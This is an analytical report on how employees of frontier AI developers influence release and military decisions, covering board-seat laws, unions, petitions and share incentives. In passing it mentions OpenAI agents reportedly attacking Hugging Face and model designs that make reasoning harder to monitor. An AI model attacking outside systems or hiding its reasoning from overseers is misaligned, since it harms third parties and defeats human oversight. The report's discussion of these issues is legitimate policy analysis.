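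China has a lower threshold than either country. Since July 2024, a company with at least 300 employees has had to put an employee representative on its board of directors, unless one sits on its board of supervisors. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, is large enough for this rule to apply. But China bans independent unions, and the official union usually helps choose these representatives, so a board seat there may give staff little freedom to oppose management.

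An American developer's German subsidiary could also become large enough that the law would require it to have worker directors. They would supervise only the subsidiary, so they would have little control over a release decided in San Francisco, just as DeepMind's directors have little control over one decided by Google.

### British rules and DeepMind

Britain has no compulsory worker directors. Its Corporate Governance Code offers listed companies three ways of hearing from their workforce, which they can combine:

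- a director appointed from the workforce
- a formal workforce advisory panel
- an existing non-executive director who takes on the job of listening to staff.

A company that uses none of these methods has to explain what it does instead. Most companies give the role to an existing non-executive director, which adds nobody to the board. A company that appoints a director from the workforce need not let workers elect that director.

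The code doesn't apply to DeepMind, which is an unlisted subsidiary of a company listed in New York. British law requires companies with more than 250 UK employees to report each year on how their directors engage with staff, but a description of staff meetings could meet this requirement. DeepMind's employees could also ask for a formal agreement on information and consultation, and a request from 2% of them would normally be enough to start negotiations. With an agreement, they might hear about the company's plans earlier, but they could not veto them.

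A union that wins recognition through Britain's statutory procedure can make the employer bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. This supports Google's reported position that it need not negotiate with DeepMind staff over military contracts, although the two sides could agree to bargain over other matters. Strikes must mainly concern matters such as terms of employment or the allocation of work. A demand that researchers be free to refuse military projects might qualify, but a demand that Google cancel its Pentagon agreement probably would not.

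### The Warren and Baldwin bills

Elizabeth Warren's bill is the broader of the two proposals before Congress in recent years. The U.S. Senate's *Accountable Capitalism Act* (2024) would have had employees elect at least two-fifths of the directors at any company, listed or not, with more than $1 billion in annual receipts, which would include OpenAI. Independent contractors and interns would also vote, so people whom a developer hires directly to rate a model's answers could help choose the developer's board. Management officials would not vote. The bill borrows its definition of them from civil service law, and because that definition covers anyone who influences policy, it could, taken literally, exclude a senior safety researcher.

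The company could dismiss a worker director only for just cause. If it failed to seat worker directors for 180 days, it would face a fine of $50,000 to $100,000 a day. At the top rate, the fine would come to $36.5 million a year, which a frontier developer could easily afford. But the government could also revoke the federal charter that the bill would require every large company to hold.

The first version of the bill dates from August 2018, according to Senator Warren's office (2024). She introduced the latest version found for this report on 11 December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended about three weeks later.

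Tammy Baldwin's Reward Work Act, first introduced in 2018, would have given employees a third of the board seats, but only at listed companies. It would cover Alphabet, Meta and now Anthropic, but not OpenAI while it remains private. Neither bill has become law.

Under either bill, employees would get at least three seats on a seven-member board at Anthropic, because 40% of seven is 2.8 and a third is 2.3. If the trust kept its four seats, the founders' votes would no longer elect any directors. A board of ten would not change this under Warren's bill, because employees would take four seats and the trust would need the other six for a majority.

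### American labour law and a letter against a release

Suppose that 12 researchers at an American developer sign a letter asking their managers to postpone a model.

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even without a union. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, two people are enough, and the company can't fire them for joining a group or planning demands. The law probably protects the 12 employees if they complain that managers punish testers who report failures, or that the testing team is too small for the work. It probably doesn't protect them if they object only that the model will help criminals. The federal labour board ruled similarly in 2004, when it refused to protect nursing home staff who had reported excessive heat to the state, because they had acted for the residents and not for themselves.

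The researchers could not avoid this by pointing out that a catastrophe would also ruin their working conditions. Astral Codex Ten explains that the harm to working conditions would have to be greater than the harm to everything else. The researchers could still strike over the release, but the company could lawfully fire them for it. If the strike were protected, the company could not fire them for striking, but it could hire permanent replacements.

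The protection is also weaker in practice than in law. A Columbia law professor argues in the Deccan Herald that employers who illegally fire organisers face almost no penalty and can delay recognising a union for months or years.

The act does not cover supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who shape an employer's policies. In 1980 it ruled that Yeshiva University did not have to bargain with its professors, because they largely ran its academic affairs. If one of the 12 leads a team, the act may not protect her. The same could be true of a researcher on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether to release models. The more power a developer gives its safety staff over releases, the more easily it can argue that they are managers.

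**Employer-dominated organisations.** The company might respond to the letter by creating and funding an employee safety council. This could be illegal, because the act bars employers from dominating or supporting a body that deals with them about working conditions. Congress wanted to stop companies from setting up unions they controlled. A council that discussed only the dangers of models would probably be legal, but one that also negotiated over testers' workloads might not be. Appointing a worker director carries less legal risk, since she votes on the board's decisions instead of bargaining with it. The risk would grow if the company also paid for a permanent staff committee to nominate her and pass on complaints.

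If researchers at an AI developer form a union and win recognition, the company must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, though it doesn't have to agree to anything. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that a cleaning company did not have to bargain over its decision to drop a customer. The Court gave the type and design of a product as an example of a decision with only an indirect effect on employment, and a model release seems similar. The union could demand talks about the effects of a release, such as night shifts for the staff who monitor the model. It could also ask for a delay, but the company could refuse to discuss one, and the union could not lawfully hold up a pay agreement to press for one.

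A researcher who takes her concerns to a regulator may have separate whistleblower protection, for example under California's 2025 law on frontier AI, but that law does not give her a vote on whether to release a model.

### Works councils and AI used at work

A German works council can do more than an American union to stop an employer's use of AI, as long as the AI is for the employer's own staff. A company needs the council's consent to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and has to pay for an expert if the council must assess an AI system. French works councils have only a right to consultation, but courts enforce it. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend new AI tools that it had begun using before the consultation ended.

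A works council at a German subsidiary of OpenAI could therefore object if the company gave staff there GPT-6 Astra as a coding agent that recorded their output, but it would have no right to object if OpenAI sold the same model to an army. Councils at larger German firms can get information about production plans, but they can't block a sale.

Even when the company uses AI internally, the council could act only for employees in its own country, and mainly to protect them from surveillance and other harms at work. For example, it could demand that the employer stop a coding agent from recording how fast an engineer types, but it would have no power to ask what the agent is helping her build.

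## What staff have achieved without board seats

Staff at AI companies with no works council, recognised union or seat on the board have often tried to influence what their employers build and sell by signing letters, threatening to quit and arguing with executives on internal message boards. In 2023, OpenAI staff forced out most of the company's board within days. But only one of the campaigns below, at Google in 2018, clearly changed a deployment decision.

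| Episode | Demand | Staff involved | Main leverage | Outcome | Deployment decision changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Leave a Pentagon drone project | About 4,000 | Publicity and resignations | Google let the contract lapse | Yes |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | Reinstate Sam Altman and replace the board | More than 700 | Threat to move to Microsoft | Altman returned and most directors left | No |
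| Google, April 2026 | Refuse classified military work | More than 600 | Publicity | Google signed the agreement | No |
| DeepMind London, from May 2026 | Union recognition and limits on military use | Up to 1,200 covered | Possible strikes | Ballot still to come in December | No |
| OpenAI, May to September 2026 | Distance from a political group | Unknown | Risk of losing researchers to rivals | Greg Brockman withheld $25 million | No |
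| OpenAI, October 2026 | Open discussion and outside monitoring | Three, after their dismissal | Publicity | OpenAI repeated earlier promises | No |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Government action to pace AI development | 1,386 | Support across several companies | Chief executives backed the idea | Not visibly |

### The revolt that restored Sam Altman

OpenAI's board existed partly to check the chief executive. In 2023 its six members owed their duty to the charity's mission, not to investors, and could dismiss him without asking shareholders. Four of them dismissed him on 17 November.

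Two days later, talks to bring Altman back were failing. Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* reproduces texts between Altman and Mira Murati, the interim chief executive, that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. When Altman asked whether the team should send the board a letter, Murati replied that it wouldn't matter, because the directors didn't care if everyone quit. Just before midnight he suggested that she and her colleagues get "a petition of everyone saying they will quit". By the next morning the petition had nearly 500 signatures, including that of Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed. They demanded that the whole board resign and that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, get their jobs back.

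Microsoft made the threat to quit believable. People who quit in protest normally give up their salaries, but Murati had a line for the petition saying that Microsoft would give every OpenAI employee a job at the same pay, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed it when she asked. The organisers planned to share this privately and leave it out of the public version. Altman also told Murati that if the plan to save the company failed, they would still have a new venture, with the computing power and the intellectual property. Staff could therefore threaten to continue the same work under another owner. Many also held OpenAI shares, whose value depended on the company staying intact.

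The organisers' position was less secure than it looked. Murati asked Nadella to show support publicly because other companies were already trying to recruit her technical staff, and she feared losing researchers to Google DeepMind or to Musk. If the researchers had left for different companies, Altman would have had much less bargaining power.

On 21 November Murati told Microsoft that the two sides had agreed. Altman would return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo stayed. Altman did not regain his board seat until the following March.

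OpenAI's staff defeated the board that was supposed to restrain the chief executive. This did not spread control of the company very widely, since the main winners were Altman and Microsoft, the investor that had offered everyone a job. It is hard to know how many signatories actively wanted Altman back. Once most of the company had signed, even doubters had reason to join them, because anyone who refused risked being left in a firm with no researchers.

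A worker director's vote could not have prevented Altman's dismissal. If she had joined him and Brockman in opposing it, the other four directors would still have won by four votes to three. She might have warned the four how staff would react, but only if they had told her about their plan, and they did not tell Brockman, the board's chair.

### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave it, and around a dozen resigned. According to a law professor's article in the Deccan Herald, staff also asked pointed questions at company meetings and set up an online group to discuss ways of protesting. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance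 that violated international norms.

Google gave up little money. Its head of cloud computing had told staff that the contract was worth only about $9 million, although a larger military business might have followed.

The contract lapsed in 2019, so staff did change what their company supplied to a military, but the Pentagon kept the ability they had protested against. Lovely reports that Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work, and that Maven later became the Pentagon's way of using Anthropic's models on classified material. According to Computer Weekly, the military has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the Iran war.

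### The April 2026 letter on classified work

In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified military work. They argued that only a complete refusal could guarantee that Google stayed out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Earlier in the year, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI had signed a joint letter against those two uses. Google made an agreement with the Pentagon anyway.

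One change since 2018 was that a much smaller share of staff signed. The Maven signatories were nearly one in 20 of the people then working at Google's parent company. The April 2026 signatories were about one in 300, because the company had more than doubled in size and far fewer people signed.

They also had more reason to fear being fired. In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract that Google and Amazon share with the Israeli government.

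Staff could no longer hold Google to its 2018 commitment, because the company had removed it from its website in February 2025. DeepMind's staff had also lost an older protection. Lovely recounts that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that no military would use the laboratory's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence the laboratory built. The board met once, in 2015.

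Pichai could also see that refusing the Pentagon had become riskier. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted comparable contracts, according to Mint, so the Pentagon had other suppliers. When Anthropic insisted on excluding domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the government called it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products.

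That cost probably mattered more than the smaller number of signatures, although the evidence cannot separate the two. Anthropic's leaders accepted it because they objected to the same uses as many of their staff. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that researchers also made it harder for Anthropic to reach a deal with the Pentagon afterwards. Staff pressure may somewhat affect a military contract when executives already have doubts about it. Google's executives wanted their contract and went ahead despite a letter from 600 people.

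### The union campaign at DeepMind in London

DeepMind's British staff then turned to a union. In early May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) members who voted at DeepMind backed a request for recognition. Fortune (2026) pointed out that there had been no vote among employees generally, although many headlines said that DeepMind's staff had voted to unionise. The result is therefore weak evidence of what staff outside the union think.

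The staff behind the campaign want a right to refuse certain work, an end to the use of Google's AI by the Israeli and US militaries, a restored weapons pledge and an independent ethics body. The formal request for recognition was much narrower. According to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*, the CWU and another union, Unite, asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, in line with the limits of British law.

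Google declined the unions' request for recognition in May but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) presented the talks as a historic first. Reuters explained that they also delayed any attempt to force recognition. The two sides had 20 working days to talk and could extend that period. The unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can impose recognition, only if the talks failed.

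On 1 December, nearly seven months after asking for recognition, the unions still did not have it, and the staff ballot had not yet taken place. According to Steinhorn, the unions need more votes for than against, and the organisers hope that over half the office will take part. A third union, Prospect, made a separate agreement with Google in November. The agreement does not grant recognition, but it lets Prospect speak to Google's employees across the UK (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*).

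The campaign's supporters believe they could hurt the company by stopping work. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind worries a great deal about losing staff and has had no layoffs for years. Organisers have discussed "research strikes", in which staff would keep working but avoid anything likely to improve products such as Gemini significantly. A manager can't easily tell a research strike from a month in which the experiments went badly, so a strike would be hard to punish but might also go unnoticed for a long time.

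Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had helped organise the campaign, resigned in October over Google's military work. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* describes how she used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after the Pentagon agreement. She now thinks petitions were not enough and that staff should have gone on strike. Google rejects her claim that its technology helps harm civilians.

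Her resignation did bring change on a different issue. DeepMind's employment contracts barred researchers from criticising the company for life, and Liguori made this public. According to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*, a French account of a Washington Post investigation, Google told staff it would not enforce the clause against people who had left, and that the clause would no longer apply to new recruits after they left. Existing staff wanted the same change in their own contracts, and by December the company was considering it. This has no direct effect on the Pentagon agreement, but it could help later campaigns, since most campaigns so far have relied mainly on publicity.

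### Greg Brockman's political donations

In 2026, OpenAI staff objected to personal political donations by Brockman, the company's president. He and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that had campaigned against state regulation of AI. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), an Arabic account of reporting by the news site Semafor, says that Brockman had promised another $25 million.

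Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May at which employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to explain the company's links with Leading the Future. On 1 June OpenAI published a statement saying that it did not direct the group and that no outside political group spoke for it. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees the statement before it came out. Two researchers publicly welcomed it, and one said staff could now show it to people working in Congress.

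The statement did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up the group. An operative who ran an affiliated organisation also told Transformer that OpenAI was one of its funders and had a say. Leading the Future replied that it had never received money from OpenAI and made its own decisions, and OpenAI said that Lehane had no current involvement. Staff had no way to check the public statement they had won.

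At the end of September Brockman cancelled the second $25 million and expressed regret that the group's activities had reflected badly on OpenAI. According to Emarat Al Youm, staff had warned on the company's internal message system that his donations could drive researchers to Anthropic. It is unclear how many staff complained. Their complaints mattered because the best researchers are so scarce. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to embrace regulation to keep those researchers.

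OpenAI's own lobbying changed over the same months. Employees complained about its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, and the company withdrew that support and endorsed a stricter bill. At the last minute, it also backed a Californian bill on independent audits. Staff told Curi that they had helped bring about these changes. OpenAI credited what it was learning about its technology, and people close to the companies pointed to growing public hostility to AI. All three could have contributed.

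No deployment decision changed, but there may still have been an effect on outsiders. A company that stops resisting regulation makes it easier for legislators to limit what it can do. The group continued to operate, with $25 million from each of the two founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October, the day after The New York Times reported Brockman's decision, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had publicly expressed alarm about the direction of AI development.

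OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the investigation. The investigation began after a September article described Astra's design, which reportedly makes the model's reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected the three of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones.

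The researchers deny breaking any rules. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In posts published in the Indian Express article *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He points out that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations.

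On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's directors and its safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They asked OpenAI to let outside monitors in as promised, to keep its models' reasoning open to inspection, and to protect open discussion, which they feared the dismissals had discouraged.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had found a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They were finalising contracts with outside assessors, and agreed that the whole industry should keep its models open to monitoring.

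Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported both accounts and noted that OpenAI had not given more specific reasons. Astral Codex Ten has since written that the accusation of leaking seems to be false, and suspects OpenAI was angry about the article and punished people close to the subject. That may be right, but OpenAI has not published its evidence, and nobody outside the company has been able to test it.

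Wang urged her former colleagues to take a stand. No mass threat to quit appears to have followed, and thezvi observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that people still at OpenAI had made no comment. They may have been afraid, or may not have known what the investigation found.

Either way, having scarce skills did not protect these three. OpenAI could manage without a few researchers it no longer trusted, though it had good reason to fear losing hundreds at once in 2023.

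### Why chief executives could support "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for a collective slowdown in AI development. It had 1,386 signatures when Wang wrote about it. She guessed that this was 8 to 10% of everyone working at frontier developers, which implies a total of about 14,000 to 17,000 people. The share would be far smaller if all of Google's and Meta's employees were counted.

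The petition asked the US government to pace development, so it did not require any company to fall behind its competitors. That made it much easier for management to accept than the letter about Google's Pentagon agreement. In September Dario Amodei also called for a slower pace, and Altman agreed. Their companies promised to let independent evaluators work inside them.

These promises were still incomplete when OpenAI answered the three researchers in October. No company is known to have delayed a release because of the petition. OpenAI held back Astra in August after a security incident and shelved its successor after poor test results. Both decisions might have been easier because so many staff were asking for restraint, but there is no direct evidence of that.

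### Staff organisations that would bargain across companies

If one developer slows down, it may only give another the lead. Astral Codex Ten proposes that staff deal with this by organising at several companies and negotiating with each other. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already helps interested employees, though the organisers don't expect to form officially recognised unions.

The essay's example is a looped transformer, a design that would make a model's reasoning harder to follow. Suppose Altman tells OpenAI's researchers to build one because Anthropic will if they don't. OpenAI's staff organisation asks its counterpart at Anthropic whether it would strike if Anthropic built one. If it would, both groups can refuse, and neither company has to fear that the other will build one first.

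Some invented numbers make the logic clearer. They give the benefit to one company, depending on what it and its rival do.

| One company's choice | If its rival waits | If its rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | 1 |
| Build, with no strike | 8 | 3 |
| Build, with a strike that costs 4 | 4 | −1 |

Without strikes, each company does better by building, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build and get a payoff of 3 each, although each would get 5 if both waited. If a strike lowers the builder's payoff by 4, each does better by waiting.

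**Replacing the strikers.** The company must lose more than 3 from the strike, or it would still gain by building alone. It could reduce that loss by replacing the strikers, or by firing them if the law did not protect the strike. Astral Codex Ten argues that frontier researchers are too hard to replace in large numbers, and that firing them would be a public relations disaster. This is convincing for a strike by a large part of a research team, but less so for the essay's example of a walkout by a "dozen top AI researchers", because OpenAI has dismissed three well-known researchers and survived the publicity. A strike will also hurt the company less as AI takes over more of the research.

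Astral Codex Ten concedes that companies outside the agreement, such as Meta or DeepSeek, could still build the looped transformer. In the invented example, a strike could still force the two organised companies to wait, but each would now get 1 instead of 5, and the dangerous design would exist anyway. Their staff would therefore have much less reason to strike. The essay answers that an agreement between two companies could become an industry standard or a starting point for governments. That is possible, but the plan would then depend on government action, and staff organisations were meant to make up for the lack of it. It is also hard to see how Chinese researchers could join, since China bans independent unions.

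If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with each other not to build a product, they might break antitrust law. The law gives workers more freedom to make agreements, which is why Astral Codex Ten wants staff to negotiate. In 1945, however, the US Supreme Court ruled that a New York electricians' union had lost its protection from antitrust law by joining with businesses to restrain trade. In the 1930s and 1940s, the union had made agreements with local manufacturers and contractors that kept outside equipment off the city's market. In 1965 the Court said that a union could also lose its protection by agreeing with one group of employers to impose terms on others.

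The looped transformer example comes close to this, because Altman's own warning about Anthropic prompts the call. Astral Codex Ten admits that the plan may be on the border of legality. Its legality would depend largely on whether the chief executives had quietly arranged it and whether the demand had a plausible link to working conditions. The essay plays down the risk because a court case might last longer than the time left before AI matches human abilities, and any penalty would probably be weak. Employees with savings might worry more, since companies that win antitrust claims in American courts can recover three times their losses.

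An agreement on safety team staffing, or on protection for people who report problems, would be safer legally but would do less to slow a release.

Staff organisations could be useful even without negotiating across companies. Astral Codex Ten suggests they could demand a date by which the promised evaluators must start work, or information on how much computing power each kind of research gets. It also argues that they would make executives' promises more credible. A chief executive who says his company will stop at a certain danger level is easier to believe when his researchers have said they will strike if it doesn't.

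A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that some people at Anthropic were warming to the idea of organising, and that some of them were particularly worried about corporate governance that would centralise power. The same employee thinks Anthropic's staff are unusually devoted to their founder, so this is at best an account of a minority by someone at a rival company.

### Staff pressure compared with a board seat

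Staff can use pressure against decisions that never come to a board. Brockman was spending his own money, so a worker director would have had no vote on how he spent it, and Alphabet's directors would rarely discuss a clause in DeepMind's employment contracts. Pressure can also work where founders control the board. At Meta's next annual meeting, Mark Zuckerberg could replace any director who had opposed him, but replacing several hundred researchers would be much harder.

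Staff without board seats have very unequal influence. Curi describes a small group of elite researchers, some with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies now need their approval for deals with the government. An administrator can sign the same letter as these researchers, but her signature carries less weight because executives aren't worried about losing her to a competitor such as Anthropic. In an election for a worker director, her vote would count as much as a researcher's. Staff pressure can shift some control from executives to a few dozen people whom nobody elected.

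A worker director would keep her seat after a protest ends. Google's staff won a pledge on weapons in 2018, but the company dropped it seven years later without needing anyone's consent. If changing the pledge had required board approval, a worker director could at least have argued against it and told the other directors what staff had given up in return for it.

A worker director could see evidence that protesters can't. When OpenAI accused three employees of mishandling information, their colleagues had to decide whether to defend them without knowing what the company had found. A worker director could have asked for the investigation report, questioned the security team, and told staff whether she was satisfied, without revealing the report's contents. She would have needed protection from dismissal, as German worker directors have, because a company could otherwise accuse her of mishandling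 information too.

Board seats and staff pressure could strengthen each other. A lone worker director who would otherwise lose a vote might persuade the other directors if they believed that a quarter of the research staff would leave over the issue. But she would be the only person who knew both what the board was about to approve and how strongly staff felt, and her duty of secrecy could prevent her from telling staff in time for them to threaten to leave.

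## Whether employees would restrain their company, and for how long

A worker director is likely to be about as cautious as the employees who elect her. Many employees of frontier developers have said publicly that AI development may need to slow down, but many also own shares that could lose value if it did.

### Caution among staff and executives

Political donations at OpenAI are the clearest evidence that staff are more cautious than management. Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports candidates who want tighter safety rules for frontier developers. It exists partly to counter the network that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has funded. People who named OpenAI as their employer also gave about $220,000 directly to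 three candidates, including Alex Bores. Brockman's side spent about $8.2 million opposing Bores.

One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of the $215,000. The seven donors are a tiny part of OpenAI's staff, and people who donate to political groups usually care more about the issue than their colleagues do. The donations show that some researchers strongly disagree with Brockman, but they are weak evidence of what the average employee thinks.

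At Anthropic, by contrast, workers and executives donate to the same political side, and OpenAI's biggest staff donors also took that side, according to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026).

Some senior people are openly cautious too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the staff petition for a way to slow AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Sam Altman has put off OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027, citing safety concerns.

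akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the petition's list of signatories on 28 July, when it had 1,134. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic's signatories were equal to about a tenth of its September workforce. Nearly a quarter of all signatories were anonymous, perhaps because they feared for their jobs. The employees who did not sign may have disagreed, felt the same fear, or never got round to it.

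Some staff have privately gone further than the petition. In *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026), six of the dozen employees interviewed across the companies said that AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards.

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of staff at frontier developers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposed one in May 2026, as the first step towards a walkout that would begin once an agreed condition was met. The nearest substitute is a Cybernews survey of 103 published AI researchers, who were not chosen for working at frontier developers. Almost 40% of them wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In a poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say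 AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The questions differed, so the figures can't be compared directly, but they give no reason to think researchers are more cautious than the public.

The Brookings essay suggests that staff might be more cautious than their bosses because they hear more criticism, have less pride invested in earlier decisions, and have less incentive to maximise the share price. The last reason has become less convincing as employees' shares have become more valuable.

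### What a delay costs an employee with shares

In 2025 Anthropic let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell back up to a fifth of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each. The price valued the company at $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts the company's value at its November 2026 listing at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic issued more stock in between, so the share price rose less than the company's value, but the shares that early staff kept still became worth many times more.

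KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees will become millionaires as they sell their shares, but that they cannot sell or give away most of those shares until spring 2027. Until then, they can see the price every day but cannot protect themselves from a fall.

An employee who holds $5 million in shares and expects a model's delay to cut the share price by 10% would expect to lose $500,000 by casting the deciding vote for the delay. A fall of that size is realistic, since Anthropic's shares fell 21% between opening at $111.50 on 19 November and closing at $87.64 on 23 November.

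Her vote will rarely decide anything, though. Suppose it has a one in 1,000 chance of deciding who becomes the worker director, and that the director then casts the deciding vote on 31% of proposals, as on a board of seven where everyone votes independently. The expected cost of voting for a cautious candidate is 0.001 × 0.31 × $500,000, or about $155, so she can easily afford to vote on principle.

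A worker director with the same shares has a much harder choice, because voting for the delay would cost her about $155,000 in expectation. Candidates may therefore be sincere when they promise caution and later find the promise expensive to keep.

Independent directors may have less at stake. Financial Express reports that Reed Hastings, who leads Anthropic's independent directors, held 9,410 shares before the listing. A 10% fall from the price on 23 November would cost him about $82,000, although a charitable fund he set up had expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of the stock. A company could reduce the worker director's conflict of interest by replacing her shares with cash at the price on the day of her election, but some people might then stand for election to cash out.

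Owning shares can also make employees cautious, since a disaster could ruin the company. Suppose that launching a model now might cause an accident that halves the share price, and that a delay would remove this danger but cut the price by 10%. An employee who cared only about her wealth would want the delay if the chance of an accident was above 20%. If the chance was 10%, she would want to launch, even if the accident would also kill strangers.

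DeepMind's founders have acted on both principle and financial interest. Lovely recounts that in 2014 they turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much as Google's, partly because Mark Zuckerberg wouldn't accept an independent ethics board. When they tried to break away in 2017, Google raised salaries and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed.

### Charitable pledges and votes without economic rights

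About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its scheme for donating shares. According to Canelakes, the company matches share pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. The table shows how much a 10% fall in the share price would cost the hypothetical employee.

| Pledge from $5m in shares (illustrative) | Her own loss | Loss to her charities |
|---|---|---|
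| None | $500,000 | None |
| Half, matched one for one | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Half, matched three for one | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |

Pledging half her shares halves her own loss, but a fall in the share price could now cost causes she cares about up to $1 million. If she believes her charities save lives, their loss may be a stronger reason to oppose a delay than her own wealth was. Canelakes cites an estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion and will attract another $53 billion in matching shares, at a share price of $95. A 10% fall in that price would reduce the total by $7.6 billion.

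The founders have the same mixture of motives. Their pledge to give away 80% of their stock would have been worth nearly $80 billion in October, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). By the time of the listing, it was worth $112 billion. The prospectus describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, so it is only a statement of intent.

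Giving staff votes without economic rights does not solve this problem either. Anthropic's Class E stock has no financial value, but an employee who votes with it may also own ordinary shares, and a delay would reduce their value. Giving equal votes to staff with very few shares would do more to separate votes from wealth.

### Who counts as a worker

The Brookings essay describes the line between worker and boss at AI companies as a gradient. Anthropic plans to issue its employee stock to all employees except the co-founders, which would include the finance chief, Krishna Rao. He has about 9.5 million shares and options, worth more than $800 million at the 23 November price, before subtracting the cost of exercising the options. A rule that excluded managers would exclude him, but it might also exclude a researcher who leads a team of three.

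Who gets to vote could easily decide the result. In the next table, a cautious candidate runs against one who wants faster releases. All the figures are invented.

| Group added to the electorate | Voters | Support for the cautious candidate | Her total share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 60% | 60% |
| Other technical and office staff | 2,000 | 40% | 47% |
| Sales staff | 2,000 | 30% | 40% |
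| Contractors | 1,000 | 40% | 40% |
| Data labellers | 10,000 | 65% | 56% |

The candidate wins if only researchers vote, loses if other employees vote too, and wins again if data labellers are also included. The real percentages could be quite different. Researchers see the test results and have thought about the dangers more than most, but they also tend to have large stock awards and want people to use the model they have spent a year building. Sales staff may earn bonuses that depend on having something new to sell, but they may also be the first to hear from customers when a model is unreliable.

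Contractors usually own no stock, so a delay would not reduce their wealth the way it would for an employee with $5 million in shares. But a company can often end their contracts at short notice, so they may be reluctant to support a candidate whom management dislikes. A secret ballot would help with this, though not if a contractor wanted to campaign.

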